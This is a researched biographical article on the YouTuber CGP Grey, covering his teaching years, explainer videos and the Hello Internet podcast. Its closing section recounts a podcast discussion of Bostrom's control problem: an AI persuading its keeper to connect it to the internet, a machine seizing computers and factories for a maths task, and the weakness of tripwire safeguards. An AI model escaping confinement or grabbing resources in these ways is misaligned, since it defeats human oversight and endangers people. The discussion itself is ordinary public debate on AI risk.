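# CGP Grey: from physics teacher to educational YouTuber and podcaster

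## Teaching physics in London and starting the channel

CGP Grey is the public name of an American who makes educational videos in the United Kingdom. He taught physics in London, started a YouTube channel in August 2010 and had a million subscribers by 2013. The channel mainly publishes explainers, which are short narrated videos, usually animated, that answer one question or show how one system works. Topics include how gerrymandering distorts elections and how England differs from Great Britain. Grey has also hosted two podcasts, Hello Internet with the video maker Brady Haran and Cortex with the podcaster Myke Hurley.

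Audiences know Grey by his narration and the stick figure with glasses that represents him on screen. By June 2012, his practice of not showing his face was well known enough to joke about. In a video by the science channel Veritasium, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, Haran promises viewers the "first, unauthorized picture of CGP Grey", starts to ask him a question and finds him gone.

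In a 2013 question-and-answer video, transcribed in VoiceTube's *Q&A with Grey #2 (One Million Subscribers)*, Grey responded to a viewer who had asked whether the stick figures were an attempt at a unique look. "No it's just that I can't draw," he said. The video contains only hints about why he stays off camera. He calls himself a social recluse and declines to name his biggest change of opinion because it is too personal to share with a million people. The CGP Grey homepage has links to the videos and podcasts but no biography.

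Most of what follows about the years before 2011 therefore comes from Grey himself, who shared it bit by bit, mainly in 2013 and 2014, in answers to viewers and in conversation with Haran. These are recollections, some told for comic effect, and they use round numbers.

### From New York State to a London classroom

In his 500,000-subscriber question-and-answer video, from February 2013, Grey said he had two degrees from a college in New York State, one in physics and one in sociology. He told more of the story in *H.I. #10*, an episode of Hello Internet that he and Haran recorded on 16 April 2014.

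Grey told Haran that each course at his school began with a sheet explaining how the final grade was calculated. Typically, four tests counted for half, ten quizzes for 40 per cent and homework for 10 per cent. Homework took hours every night, so Grey accepted a zero for it, studied for the tests and got A-minuses and B-pluses. He spent the free time reading. His college application was thin because he had joined almost no clubs, so he attached a list of the books he had read over the previous ten years. He later thought better work habits would have helped him, but he could think of no argument that would have persuaded him at fourteen.

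Grey remembered college as four of the best and most transformative years of his life. He said that without finishing his degree he could not have entered graduate school in economics or, after that, teacher training. In 2014 he spoke of getting into the economics programme, a master's in the United Kingdom, but did not say how it turned out. He gave no year for the move either, but in the 2013 video he mentioned having spent more than a decade talking mostly to British people, which suggests he moved in the early 2000s.

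Grey trained through a Postgraduate Certificate in Education (PGCE), a one-year course for people who already hold a degree in the subject they want to teach. He liked the course and its mentors. He estimated that about forty trainee physics teachers started with him and that eight of his group finished. Most of the forty had arrived eager to inspire the next generation, but during the year he noticed that those keenest to change young minds were the most likely to leave. His own friends were pragmatic and looked forward to the summer holidays, and few of them dropped out. He thought that at most one or two of the eight who finished were idealists.

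Grey's first explanation was that people choose among the jobs they can see, and everyone has watched teachers at work for years, so teaching attracts too many applicants who only think they know the job. He compared this to opening a restaurant. His second was that trainees discover during the course what the job actually involves. Standing in front of a class is a small part of it, and a teacher may have two or three hundred pupils in a year, which leaves little time to influence any one of them. Many trainees have tutored pupils who usually wanted to learn, but now they face rooms full of people who do not love physics and would rather be elsewhere. Grey allowed that his group might have been unusual, and his recollection of forty people is weak evidence about teacher training in general. It is better evidence that he saw himself as someone who lasted because he went into the work without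 a sense of mission.

British schools were short of science teachers, especially physicists, so when Grey applied to a couple of schools, they all said yes and he took the one he liked best. The same thing happened when he changed schools. He warned a listener considering teaching not to generalise from his experience, since someone qualified in English would have a much harder time. He told Haran that teaching was a better job than many, perhaps most, and that he had even enjoyed the parents' evenings his colleagues loathed.

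### What he thought schools were doing

Grey had a warmer view of teaching than of schools. Over four episodes of Hello Internet in spring 2014, he argued that schools teach much less than they claim to.

He began with foreign languages, which he wanted to drop from the curriculum. Listeners wrote in to protest, and the next episode of Hello Internet, *H.I. #8*, released on 31 March 2014, opened with their arguments about the mental benefits of a second language. Grey accepted the benefits but thought that only people who could hold a basic conversation gained them, and that most school courses never bring pupils that far. Haran objected that physical education improves health, coordination and teamwork even though it doesn't produce athletes. This was a fair objection because it denied that the benefits start at a threshold, and Grey mostly responded by restating that they do. Grey estimated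 that Derek Muller, who runs Veritasium, had spent eight hours in person trying unsuccessfully to change his mind.

The next episode, released on 16 April, turned to the broader question of what schools are for. Its show notes, as listed in Podpedia's *H.I. No. 9*, include an article by Bryan Caplan, an economist who holds that much of a diploma's value lies in what it signals about its owner. Restating his own version of the argument in the tenth episode, Grey drew on his experience as a teacher. He said a school could predict with about 90 per cent accuracy how a child would do five years later from how the child did on arrival. He reasoned that if schooling changed pupils much, these predictions would fail more often. He also cited an economist's figures on American colleges, where some entrants have a 5 per cent chance of graduating within six years, others have a 95 per cent chance,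 and both groups can be identified at the start. He concluded that schools act largely as filters. When Haran summed this up as schools having no educational value at all, Grey protested that he had never claimed pupils learn nothing.

The inference is weaker than it sounds. If every pupil in a year group learns a great deal of physics, the strongest on arrival can still be the strongest five years later, just as predicted. Accurate predictions show that schools seldom change how their pupils rank against each other, which is discouraging for a teacher, but they don't show how much the pupils learned. Grey's other evidence bears more directly on teaching. During his PGCE he had read several papers on homework, and as he recalled, they found no significant difference in end-of-year results between pupils who had hours of it and pupils who had none. He did not name the papers, and he would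 have welcomed their conclusion when he was younger.

### A channel with a lesson in time management

Grey opened the YouTube account while he was still a teacher. His explainers came the following year, after other material had appeared on the channel. TheTVDB's episode entry *Time Management for Teachers (v2)* (2019) lists a ten-minute video of that name, dated 17 January 2011. The video offered teachers help with to-do lists, paperwork and keeping work separate from private life.

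Accounts of Grey's occupation at this time differ. The journalist Seth-Smith (2011) introduced him to British readers as "an American time management coach" in *The difference between the UK, Great Britain and England (and much more!)*, published by openDemocracy on 2 February 2011. Grey himself recalls being a physics teacher. Both descriptions would fit a schoolteacher who advised other teachers on managing their time. One video and one journalist's label are not enough to establish whether he started the channel to promote such advice.

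### The United Kingdom video

Seth-Smith was writing about a five-minute explainer, then only days old, on the difference between the United Kingdom, Great Britain and England. Many people outside Britain use the three names interchangeably. Grey's script, which he posted on his blog, opens with that confusion and the worry that British people may be laughing at those who get it wrong.

In *The Difference Between the United Kingdom, Great Britain, England*, Grey starts with the United Kingdom, the largest of the three. It is "a country of countries", made up of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. People mistake England for the whole because it is the biggest and most populous part and contains London. People from all four countries are British citizens, since none of the four issues its own passports. Grey then uses the state's full name, the United Kingdom of Great Britain and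 Northern Ireland, to introduce the second term. Great Britain is a geographical term for the island that England, Scotland and Wales share, the largest in the British Isles. People also use it for those three countries together, which Grey calls mostly right, though each country also includes smaller islands, such as the Isle of Wight, Anglesey and the Hebrides.

Grey explains Ireland the same way, as one island with two countries on it, Northern Ireland inside the United Kingdom and the Republic of Ireland outside it. He then stops to review. By this point the viewer can see that some names refer to land and others to states, and that their borders do not match.

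The title question is answerable by this stage, but the script is only about half done. Grey asks why there is British royalty on Canadian money, and the answer requires the Crown. He means the legal entity, which he likens to a corporation with a single member, the reigning monarch. From there he sorts what is left of the empire by its tie to that entity:

- The Commonwealth realms, such as Canada, Australia and Jamaica, are independent countries that keep the monarch as head of state.
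- The Crown dependencies are the Isle of Man, Jersey and Guernsey. They run their own affairs, but the United Kingdom can overrule their laws.
- The British overseas territories, Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands among them, never became independent and rely on the United Kingdom for defence.

A second review puts everything into one picture, which the blogger marco described as a Venn diagram in *The United Kingdom, Great Britain and England Explained*. A Venn diagram suits the material, which is difficult because the sets overlap.

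Some of the simplifications go too far. Grey calls the four countries "co-equal and sovereign", but sovereignty lies with the Parliament at Westminster, which has devolved some powers to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. He also ties the word "Irish" to the Republic, though many people in Northern Ireland also call themselves Irish. The script is now out of date in placing the United Kingdom in the European Union and Barbados among the realms. Open Culture's *The Difference Between the United Kingdom, Great Britain and England* (2019) recommended the video to new readers with the label "Pre-Brexit" in the headline.

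The film spread fast, and users of the discussion site MetaFilter were already sharing it on 31 January 2011. In the MetaFilter thread *The U.K. Explained for non-residents* (2011), one user wished the narrator would stop to breathe and another asked for a sequel on British money before decimalisation. Seth-Smith thought that plenty of natives could use the lesson as well. Free Technology for Teachers' *Video*, by a former world geography teacher whose pupils could not see why the three names mattered, recommended the film for class but warned that it was so fast that pupils might need to watch it twice.

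Grey immediately followed the success of the United Kingdom video by putting a poster of its last slide on his site and asking readers to help with additions for a second version. Two weeks before the video, he had been telling teachers how to handle their paperwork. By 1 December 2011, when a MetaFilter user posted a list of his work, MetaFilter's *C.G.P. Grey* (2011), he had made explainers on the alternative vote, gerrymandering, mixed-member proportional representation, daylight saving time, the definition of a continent and the case against the American penny. The timing suggests that the response showed him there was an audience for explainers, although he may have meant to make them all along.

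### From the classroom to a million subscribers

For a while Grey taught and made videos at the same time. In 2013 a viewer asked whether his students had known about the channel. Grey said that he never talked about it, but that some of them knew anyway and it was impossible to express how little they cared. He added that his lessons were nothing like hour-long CGP Grey videos.

According to Podpedia's *CGP Grey*, an encyclopedia page by fans of the podcasts, he left teaching in 2012 to make videos full-time. The year comes from the fans, not from Grey, but it is plausible. In their 2013 exchange, both the viewer and Grey referred to his teaching as something in the past, and in Hello Internet's *H.I. #4*, from 18 February 2014, Haran mentions in passing that Grey used to be a teacher.

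Grey's reasons for leaving teaching are less clear than the year he left. In April 2014 he told Haran how uncomfortable it had been to see, year after year, that pupils left school much as their results on arrival had predicted. But he was explaining his view of schools rather than his decision to leave, and in the same conversation he described his time as a teacher as generally positive. Money must have played some part. By 2013 his income from the videos depended on how many he released. He was releasing one about every five weeks and told viewers that a weekly schedule would multiply his earnings by five. He also offered subscriptions, signed posters, T-shirts and mugs. None of this shows what the channel earned in 2012, or how that compared with a physics teacher's salary.

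The channel reached 500,000 subscribers around February 2013 and one million before the end of the year. Grey marked the million with his second question-and-answer video, where he complained that the number was too large for a "monkey-derived brain" to grasp. To make it feel real, he used YouTube's data to build a spreadsheet where viewers could enter their city's population and get an estimate of how many subscribers lived there. The estimate for London was about 9,000, which he still found "very intimidating".

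## The explainer videos and how they are made

In most of his explainer videos, Grey narrates his own script at speed over simple animation, still photographs and sometimes stock footage. He traces the style to *Zero Punctuation*, a series of video-game reviews in which Ben "Yahtzee" Croshaw talks almost without pause over crude cartoon figures.

In August 2024, on the Cortex episode *Is AI Still Doom?*, Grey told Hurley that he had framed many early videos as talks with slides because he had wondered for years whether his career would turn into a stage show. Listening back to them, he thought he had not yet learned to use his voice.

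### Elections among the animals

In the same conversation, Grey said he had essentially never discussed politics directly, because people have already taken sides and arguing with the other side seems pointless. He prefers to talk about systems, and animal characters suit this because viewers have no existing loyalty to Leopard or Gorilla.

*Politics in the Animal Kingdom*, a series he began in 2011, opens with a lion giving up his throne. The queen sets the rules for choosing a new king: each citizen has one vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The usual name for this is first past the post, and Britain uses it to elect the House of Commons. Grey, in *Why Your Vote Doesn't Count*, follows one set of voters through four elections. These are the results in per cent:

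| Election | Leopard | Gorilla | Monkey | Tiger | Owl | Turtle | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Second | 26 | 28 | 18 | 15 | 13 | – | – |
| Third | 34 | 33 | 18 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Fourth | 49 | 51 | – | – | – | – | – |

After the first election Grey gives totals only for Leopard and Gorilla, but the other figures follow from the steps he describes.

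Leopard wins the first election even though 80 per cent of the animals voted for someone else. Grey adds that 5 per cent might have been enough with twenty candidates. He calls this minority rule, and it can happen when votes are split among several candidates, even if nobody votes oddly.

The drift to two parties happens because voters remember the last result. Turtle's supporters are unhappy under Leopard and see that their candidate cannot win, so they move to Gorilla, who has the best chance of beating her. Snake's supporters would like to move to Tiger, but they fear Gorilla and so back Leopard. Turtle and Snake drop out. At the next election Owl's centrist supporters split, mostly voting against whichever front-runner they dislike more, which gives Leopard 8 points and Gorilla 5. Monkey's voters then go to Gorilla and Tiger's to Leopard. Nobody's first choice has changed. Only 39 per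 cent of the animals preferred Leopard or Gorilla, and the other 61 per cent now vote for a candidate they did not want.

Years later Tiger tries again. He takes 15 per cent of the vote, mostly from Leopard, whose views are closest to his, and Gorilla wins easily. Under this spoiler effect, the better Tiger does, the more he hurts his own supporters. Grey hints that some of Tiger's campaign money came from Gorilla.

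He also gives an example of gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one side. Ten homes hold three Leopard voters, three Gorilla voters and four Owl voters, so Owl would win a single election across all ten. If two Owl voters are placed in a district with the three Leopard voters and the other two in a district with the three Gorilla voters, Owl loses both districts three to two.

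The arithmetic of minority rule is hard to dispute, but Grey's claim that a two-party system is "inevitable, unavoidable" is too strong. Political scientists call the tendency towards two parties Duverger's law, and have long had to explain exceptions such as Canada and India. Britain's 2024 general election supports the video on minority rule, since Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats with about 34 per cent of the vote. It also undercuts the two-party claim, because Labour and the Conservatives together took less than 60 per cent of the vote. Part of the difference is that Grey's animals elect one king for the whole jungle. Members of a parliament are elected in hundreds of local contests, and a party that is a distant third nationally can come first or second in many of them.

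At the end of the video, the queen wants voters to be able to back their favourite without worrying and to have more choice, and she wants a system in which boundaries don't decide results and new parties have a way in. Grey next considers the alternative vote, under which voters rank the candidates and the count removes the least popular one at a time, passing those votes to the next name on each ballot. *AV vote explained using jungle animals* (2011), a post on the blog Revert to Saved, recommended Grey's video on it to undecided voters two weeks before Britain's referendum on adopting the system, which voters rejected by roughly two to one. The post conceded that the alternative vote is still open to gerrymandering, is not proportional and still tends towards two parties, so by this account it fails much of the queen's list. It weakens the spoiler effect but doesn't abolish it. In Alaska's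 special election for Congress in August 2022, which used ranked ballots, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten the winner, Mary Peltola, if Sarah Palin had not also run.

The series later covered voting systems that aim at proportional results, and it has long been used in teaching. In *Politics in the animal kingdom*, Pushak (2016) built a talk at the University of British Columbia around Grey's examples. In MetaFilter's *CGP Grey explains the math behind the US electoral college* (2019), one user reported sharing the first-past-the-post video at least once a month.

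### Pennies and popes

In *Death to Pennies* (2011), Grey argued for abolishing the American one-cent coin, partly because it costs more to make than it is worth. The US Mint spent about 2.4 cents on each one that year.

The argument that a penny costs more to make than it is worth is weaker on its own than it sounds, because a coin can be used thousands of times, and that convenience can justify the cost. But pennies hardly circulate. People receive them as change and leave them in jars, so the Mint has to make more. By 2024 the cost of making one had risen to about 3.7 cents. President Trump told the Treasury to stop production in February 2025, and the Mint struck the last pennies for circulation that November. Existing pennies remain legal tender. Nothing connects the decision to Grey's video, and members of Congress had proposed getting rid of the coin years before he did. Ending production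 may save less than the cost of making pennies suggests if shops need more nickels, which cost almost 14 cents each to make.

*How to Become Pope* (2013) explains the papacy as a career path. A candidate rises from priest to bishop to cardinal, and the cardinals then choose a pope, almost always from among themselves. The video drew attention partly because Benedict XVI had announced his resignation on 11 February 2013. By 21 February, Lindsay Jolivet was reporting for Yahoo Canada that it had gone viral. Four days later, Aaron Blake featured it in *The Washington Post* under a headline about why popes are always so old, which is mostly because each promotion takes years. In April, the same newspaper's Caitlin Dewey, writing about another of Grey's videos on the Vatican, called him a celebrity in the niche world of educational YouTube.

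### Humans Need Not Apply

Grey usually makes a video because a subject interests him. *Humans Need Not Apply*, released on 13 August 2014, was a rare attempt to join a public debate. He felt that too few people were discussing the possibility that this wave of automation might differ from earlier ones.

Grey's central claim is that machines will replace much of human mental work, as they have already replaced much of the work of human and animal muscles. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry About Our Jobs* quotes him as calling these machines "mechanical minds". He expects the change to come soon enough to be a huge problem if society has not prepared, though not everywhere or immediately.

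Grey compares human workers to horses. Earlier technology had made horses' lives easier, and an optimistic horse might have expected the car to bring new and better horse jobs. Instead, the number of working horses collapsed. Grey says they became "unemployable" because little that a horse can do pays for its housing and hay, not because they became lazy. Roggeveen, in *Humans need not apply*, picked out this passage as terrifying. Grey thinks many capable people will end up in the same position through no fault of their own.

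Grey starts with machines viewers can see, such as Baxter, a general-purpose factory robot. Vice's *Why automation today is like computers in the 1980s*, published on the day the video was released, compared Baxter to early computers, which were also expensive and limited before they became cheap and common. Grey then discusses self-driving vehicles, which he calls "autos", and the three million Americans who drive for a living, before turning to office and creative work. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already run the N.Y. Stock Exchange*, noted his point that newspapers were already printing financial stories written by computers. A computer also composed the video's background music.

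Grey chose that order deliberately. He told Hurley that the later part mattered most to him, because intellectual and creative workers had always thought of themselves as exempt. Hurley remembered watching the video in 2014 and telling himself that automation would never take his job. Grey was delighted, since Hurley was the kind of person he had been addressing.

Economists have traditionally objected that technology destroys particular jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment. It makes goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and new kinds of work appear. Grey answers that no new work appeared for horses. But horses had little to offer besides strength, while people have moved from farms to factories to offices by learning to do something else. The comparison holds only if machines become better or cheaper than people at the new jobs as well as the old ones. The video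 makes that conceivable but doesn't show that it will happen. Grey also compares an estimate that machines could take over 45 per cent of jobs with the 25 per cent unemployment of the Great Depression, although the Depression figure counted people who were actually out of work.

In the 2024 conversation, Grey said that physical automation had come more slowly over the past ten years than he expected. Software had too, until it became "terrifyingly fast" in the last two years. He agreed that the criticism he had heard most, that he had been wrong about self-driving cars, was fair. In 2014 he had expected them to be as ordinary as taxis within a decade. In 2024 he saw driverless Waymo cars all over Phoenix, usually with what looked like a family of tourists filming inside, but he knew of only one other city where they worked in the way he had meant.

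Grey traced part of the mistake to a line in the script saying that the cars need only be better than human drivers. He now calls it the "wrongest" thing in the video, because he had not appreciated how much people would demand perfection. He suggested that people would rather run a larger risk they control than a smaller one they don't. Hurley thought people want someone to blame, and that a computer is hard to blame. Either reason could explain slow public acceptance, but neither addresses how hard the engineering was.

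### From one pair of hands to a slower channel

*Humans Need Not Apply* looks different from the other explainers because Grey used stock footage instead of animating stick figures. He was still doing everything himself, and the video was fifteen minutes, very long by his standards at the time, so animating it would have taken too long. When one clip was too short, he reversed it halfway through and waited to see whether anyone would notice, but nobody did.

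He still had no animator when Cortex began in June 2015. In the episode from 29 May 2025, he looked back on the following decade and described hiring one as a way to focus, since he no longer had to do both the writing and the animation. He described most of his later changes the same way, including travelling to write without distractions and using Apple's Vision Pro headset to shut out everything except the script. He also gave up side projects, including a secret attempt to learn to program an iPhone app, which he dropped when he decided that every hour spent on it was wasted.

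Grey made a mistake in a video about Tekoi, a disused rocket-testing site in Utah, and had to follow it with another saying that CGP Grey was wrong. He remembered this as his first public admission of an error as a creator. The experience turned out to be "fine", but it led him to check facts more strictly. He knows that going through the scripts can look obsessive to listeners, and he says that it slows him down.

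Grey shows viewers some of how he makes his videos. In November 2019 he followed a video on the Electoral College, the body that formally elects American presidents, with a 43-minute "footnote" that went through the spreadsheet behind it. He has also recorded director's commentaries for other videos, scrolling through the editing timeline and taking questions from a live chat. These let viewers see where a number came from or why a shot is there, which a fast script rarely has room to explain.

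Grey has also become more willing to throw work away. He described abandoning videos that had taken a huge amount of effort but still were not good enough. He shot and partly edited many vlogs, or informal filmed diaries, before giving up on them. He doesn't regard all of that work as wasted. His video on hexagonal chess began as a vlog at home during the pandemic and took years to finish, and he said he could not have reached it without dropping about ten other ideas.

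The videos have also become odder. Grey dates this change to his video about the Statue of Liberty, when he realised that he could embrace "creative strangeness". The biggest gamble was *Someone Dead Ruined My Life*, which grew out of a project on the name Tiffany and is about the research itself. On publication day, he was nervous that nobody would care more about the making of a video than about the video. He now estimates that 80 per cent of the people who approach him at conferences bring it up. They are presumably his keenest followers, so the figure is weak evidence of what ordinary viewers think, but he considers the gamble a success.

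Grey called the rock-paper-scissors video a nightmare to produce, and views came very slowly. He still thinks such projects are good for him as a creator. His review of US flags was the clear success among the experiments, and he says it took seven years to make. He spent most of that time looking for a way to talk about flags that nobody had tried, and he doubts that the style he found would work for any other subject.

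### Money, audience and accuracy

Grey would have struggled to afford this way of working in 2013, when, as he told viewers, his income depended on how many videos he released. Crowdfunding then gave him another source of income. Viewers helped pay for *Humans Need Not Apply* through Subbable, and Grey later moved to its successor, Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. The CGP Grey homepage still links to his Patreon page. In 2025 he told Hurley that almost every content business was shifting towards paying members, and that there were very good reasons for it. He acknowledged that some of his own work, particularly the vlogs, does not directly make money.

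By late November 2026 the channel had about 7.04 million subscribers and 1.29 billion views. *Humans Need Not Apply* has more than 18 million of those views, and Grey and Hurley recalled that it was the channel's most popular video until one on traffic overtook it. Grey keeps adjusting the packaging of old videos, and has given *Humans Need Not Apply* several titles, including *What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us*.

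Journalists have mostly admired Grey's videos. In June 2014, Robert Krulwich of NPR, the American public radio network, praised the ones that debunk comfortable myths, writing that Grey has "a curious talent for truth telling". Krulwich thought it very hard to make people unlearn something that makes them feel smart. *The Verge* was less enthusiastic about *Humans Need Not Apply* that August, saying it might be too pessimistic by the end, although its thesis stood.

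The errors in these videos are defensible points that Grey states with too much certainty. He says that the two-party system is "inevitable", that self-driving cars need only beat human drivers, and that the four countries of the United Kingdom are "co-equal and sovereign", all in the same brisk voice he uses for undisputed facts. He told Hurley that it is hard to show in a video which claims its maker holds firmly and which are closer to guesses without constant asides that would make it tedious. He describes the trade-off fairly, but he could have added "usually" to his claim in the voting video without making it tedious.

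## Hello Internet, the podcast with Brady Haran

Brady Haran is a video journalist and filmmaker based in the United Kingdom, best known for Numberphile, a YouTube channel about mathematics. Plus' *YouTube launches numberphile* (2011) announced it as one of a hundred channels that would share up to $100 million from YouTube, and recommended his chemistry series, Periodic Videos.

Haran and Grey were friends, and in January 2014 they started the podcast Hello Internet as an experiment limited to ten episodes. Halfway through, in *H.I. #5*, Grey explained that he was mainly worried about running out of things to say, perhaps after eight episodes, and wanted to see whether they could get to ten. He was also slightly worried that Haran would die on one of his trips abroad.

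Grey and Haran kept the project quiet at first. Podpedia's *H.I. No. 1* dates the first episode to 31 January and the announcement to 5 February. Grey said the first few episodes then had several hundred thousand downloads, a round figure he gave while praising the sponsor whose servers had handled them. By 2 March, a MetaFilter user was recommending the show in *Hello Internet Podcast* (2014), mostly for the interplay between the hosts. The tenth episode came out in April, and the two continued the show after that.

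### Two attitudes to being wrong

The first episode was about making mistakes in public, and the hosts disagreed partly because their jobs differed. Grey writes every word of his videos, so he is responsible for any errors in them. Haran, who mostly films experts speaking without a script, worried less about mistakes.

According to Podpedia, Grey went through the errors in his United Kingdom video, including countries shown in the wrong colour. The worst, which he said burned in his soul, was giving Ireland's official name as the Republic of Ireland, when it is Ireland. He had been listing mistakes for podcast listeners since 2014, though he later remembered the Tekoi correction as his first public admission of an error. It may have been his first in a video.

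Haran had worked in newspapers, where he had seen worse, including advice to readers to look directly at the sun. He defended speculating about breaking news with the principle "Wrong, but not for long". Grey objected that some readers would never see the correction, and he ranked newspapers and television news lowest for accuracy. Haran said he would not share the episode with his former colleagues.

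### Freebooting

The fifth episode, which Podpedia's *H.I. No. 5* dates to 26 February 2014, returned to an argument about newspapers that copy one of their videos to their own sites, put advertisements on it and keep the money. Grey had called this stealing in an earlier episode, but then decided the right word was copyright infringement. Haran thought the slip revealed what Grey really believed.

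Haran accepted that copying a video is different from punching a grandmother and taking her handbag, but he objected that the word "infringing" makes copying sound less serious. He said a starving child who takes a loaf of bread is called a thief, while a big tabloid that takes a video is said only to have infringed, although he thought the tabloid was probably doing more harm. Grey thought most of the listeners' comments favoured distinguishing copying from theft, and that a fair number wanted a new word for copying.

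Haran then suggested "freebooting", which he had found while looking up words connected with piracy. He liked that "free" suggested taking things without paying and that "booting" sounded a bit like computing. Grey assumed he had made the word up, but a dictionary defined a freebooter as a kind of pirate. Grey disliked "free", and Haran conceded that it made the offence sound fun, like freewheeling. Grey did like that the word was so old that it would seem new and came without baggage. Haran immediately used it to describe someone who had put a clip of their podcast on YouTube, and at his suggestion it became the episode's title.

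The word "freebooting" then spread beyond the show. On 17 July 2015, Will Oremus of *Slate* used it in an article about people copying YouTube videos and uploading them to Facebook, and credited Haran with bringing it back. At the end of August, the BBC reported that Facebook had announced new tools against video theft. Facebook launched another tool in April 2016, and *The Wall Street Journal* put "freebooting" in its headline, in quotation marks. Video companies had also been complaining to Facebook, so it is hard to say how much the word contributed to Facebook's response, but it did give people a short name for their complaint.

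### Follow-up and flags

Grey and Haran describe *Hello Internet* in Apple's podcast directory as the two of them talking about "YouTube, life, work, whatever". New episodes came out a little less than twice a month. The shortest numbered episode lasted 39 minutes and the longest almost three hours. The hosts spent much of the show on "follow-up", their name for going back over earlier topics and what listeners had written about them.

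Hello Internet's *H.I. #52*, released on 30 November 2015, begins with more than an hour of such talk. Grey had been trying to get rid of the voice he hears in his head when he reads. He tried software that flashes one word at a time, but at 500 words a minute he still heard the voice, only faster. Haran suspected that everyone reads in much the same way, and that Grey noticed the voice only because he kept checking for it.

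They also talked about the county flags of Liberia, which listeners had been mocking for their crude designs. Haran had grown fond of the flags and was buying Liberian stamps. A listener's redesign of the whole set impressed Grey, but Haran complained that such projects make odd flags look like all the others. Grey partly agreed, though he thought everyone deserved a flag they would be proud to attach to a backpack. Haran asked whether any Liberian had objected to the originals, and Grey admitted he had seen no Liberian opinion either way.

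The show was choosing its own flag at the time. Listeners ranked five designs on postcards, under the alternative vote that Grey had explained with jungle animals. Haran estimated that there were about 1,800 postcards by weighing the whole pile and then, after some pestering from Grey, ten of the cards. Grey said he would act like a monarch and vote only to break a tie. Both hosts hoped that no design would get more than half of the first preferences, because they wanted to go through the process of redistributing votes. A design called the Nail & Gear eventually won.

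Haran also wanted to know whether to ask for an iPad Pro for Christmas. Grey had bought one on the day of release and loved it for writing, with the script on two-thirds of the screen and his notes on the rest. After asking Haran how he worked, Grey advised against it because Haran seemed to want one mainly for the "Pro" in its name.

### Superintelligence

The last part of the episode was about artificial intelligence, a subject that follow-up had delayed for months. Grey had read *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. Until then he had been optimistic about technology and wanted more of it, faster. He had dismissed fears of killer robots because the films about them were silly. The book changed his mind "somewhat against my will". He now considered AI a threat to human existence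 on the scale of an asteroid strike, a much darker prospect than the job losses discussed in *Humans Need Not Apply*.

Grey said he was convinced because Bostrom sets out assumptions and follows them to a conclusion without metaphors. He misremembered, as he had warned he might. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl, and later compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. Grey's own metaphor was gorillas who create humans and end up in zoos.

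Haran asked whether a clever machine would also need something like greed before it became dangerous. Grey didn't think so, because germs have no thoughts yet behave as if they want to multiply. He said a computer told to solve a mathematical problem might take over other computers to work faster, then use factories to build more, until it had consumed everything and nobody was left to hear the answer. Haran admitted he felt some affection for a machine that was only desperately trying to do its maths.

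They spent longest on what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to get useful work out of such a machine without letting it do harm. Grey asked Haran to imagine sitting at a computer with no internet connection that contains an AI, which can talk and wants to be connected. Haran thought he could refuse. He said that plenty of people are smarter than he is and can't get him to do anything they like, though he allowed that a big enough gap in intelligence might make a difference. Grey had asked a number of people the same question, and they had all said that of course they would never connect it. He thought they would all end up doing so, including himself, because the machine has to succeed only once and because a program that could improve itself might soon be a thousand times smarter than anyone.

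Haran's reply is a good answer to the claim, taken by itself, that the smarter party always wins. Grey's argument depended on an enormous gap in intelligence, and he described how such a gap could arise but did not show that it would.

Haran next suggested switching off the internet, or even the electricity. Grey guessed that a month without power would kill at least a billion people. He had also toured the Hoover Dam and learned how hard it is to shut down. He wanted AI researchers to take the kind of precautions that laboratories take with smallpox, but he pictured them working on laptops with *World of Warcraft* running in the background.

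Even a solution to the control problem would have troubled Grey. He said that if the machine were conscious, locking it up to answer questions would be slavery, and that because it thinks so fast, the questions might seem to arrive millennia apart. Haran objected that "conscious" and "suffering" are emotive words. Search engines had become much better at understanding questions, but he saw no sign they were getting closer to consciousness.

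Grey agreed about search engines and changed the example to a neuron-by-neuron software copy of a human brain. Haran found this much harder. He said that either the copy was conscious or he himself had something magical in him, which he recognised as a weak argument. Grey offered another possibility, that consciousness might depend on some property of biology that software lacks, though he himself would believe a simulated brain that said it was conscious. He also recalled, warning that he might have the details wrong, that researchers had already simulated a rat's brain at about a hundredth of its normal speed. The best-known result at the time, published by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in October 2015, was a far more modest simulation of about 31,000 neurons, a tiny piece of a rat's cortex.

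Haran saw only one solution, which was not to build a superintelligence, but he didn't expect people to hold back because it was "the Mount Everest of computers". Grey agreed that people would build it if they could. He called the available safeguards "pitiful". They included confining the machine to answering questions and setting a tripwire that would erase it if it tried to reach the network. Even if a safeguard worked, somebody else's unrestricted AI might overtake the restricted one.

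Grey concluded that the control problem is unsolvable, since anything powerful enough to worry about is almost by definition beyond control. This goes further than Bostrom, who treats the problem as hard, urgent and worth working on. Grey's argument is also stronger against confining the machine than against the other main approach, giving it goals that leave it no reason to escape. He did say that what humanity wants is remarkably hard to spell out and that people disagree about it, but these difficulties, though serious, don't make the task impossible by definition.

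The episode's title, "20,000 Years of Torment", comes from the worst case Grey could imagine, which he thought extraordinarily unlikely. Someone leaves a program running overnight, it wakes up, and by morning it has experienced 20,000 years of isolation, gone insane and come to hate people. He thought it more probable that an AI would kill everyone incidentally, as builders crush ants when they dig foundations. Haran said everything Grey had told him made sense and asked how much it was stressing Grey. Grey answered that asteroid defence could wait, but AI felt like a problem for his own lifetime, and almost nothing else had unnerved him as much.

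### Audience and hiatus

Accounts agree that the show reached number one among podcasts on iTunes in the United Kingdom in 2014, and some also list the United States, Canada, Germany and Australia. According to National Math Festival's *Brady Haran*, Apple chose it as one of the best new podcasts of that year. In September 2015 Grey put the audience at about 250,000 downloads an episode. *The Guardian* included the show in its list of the 50 best podcasts of 2016, praised its "banter that is actually amusing" and picked number 66, "A Classic Episode", as its episode of the year.

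Two episodes never had a digital release. One came out on vinyl in November 2016, and the other, about two minutes long, on wax cylinder in June 2019. From April 2019 the hosts also made an after-show, *Goodbye Internet*, for paying supporters on Patreon.

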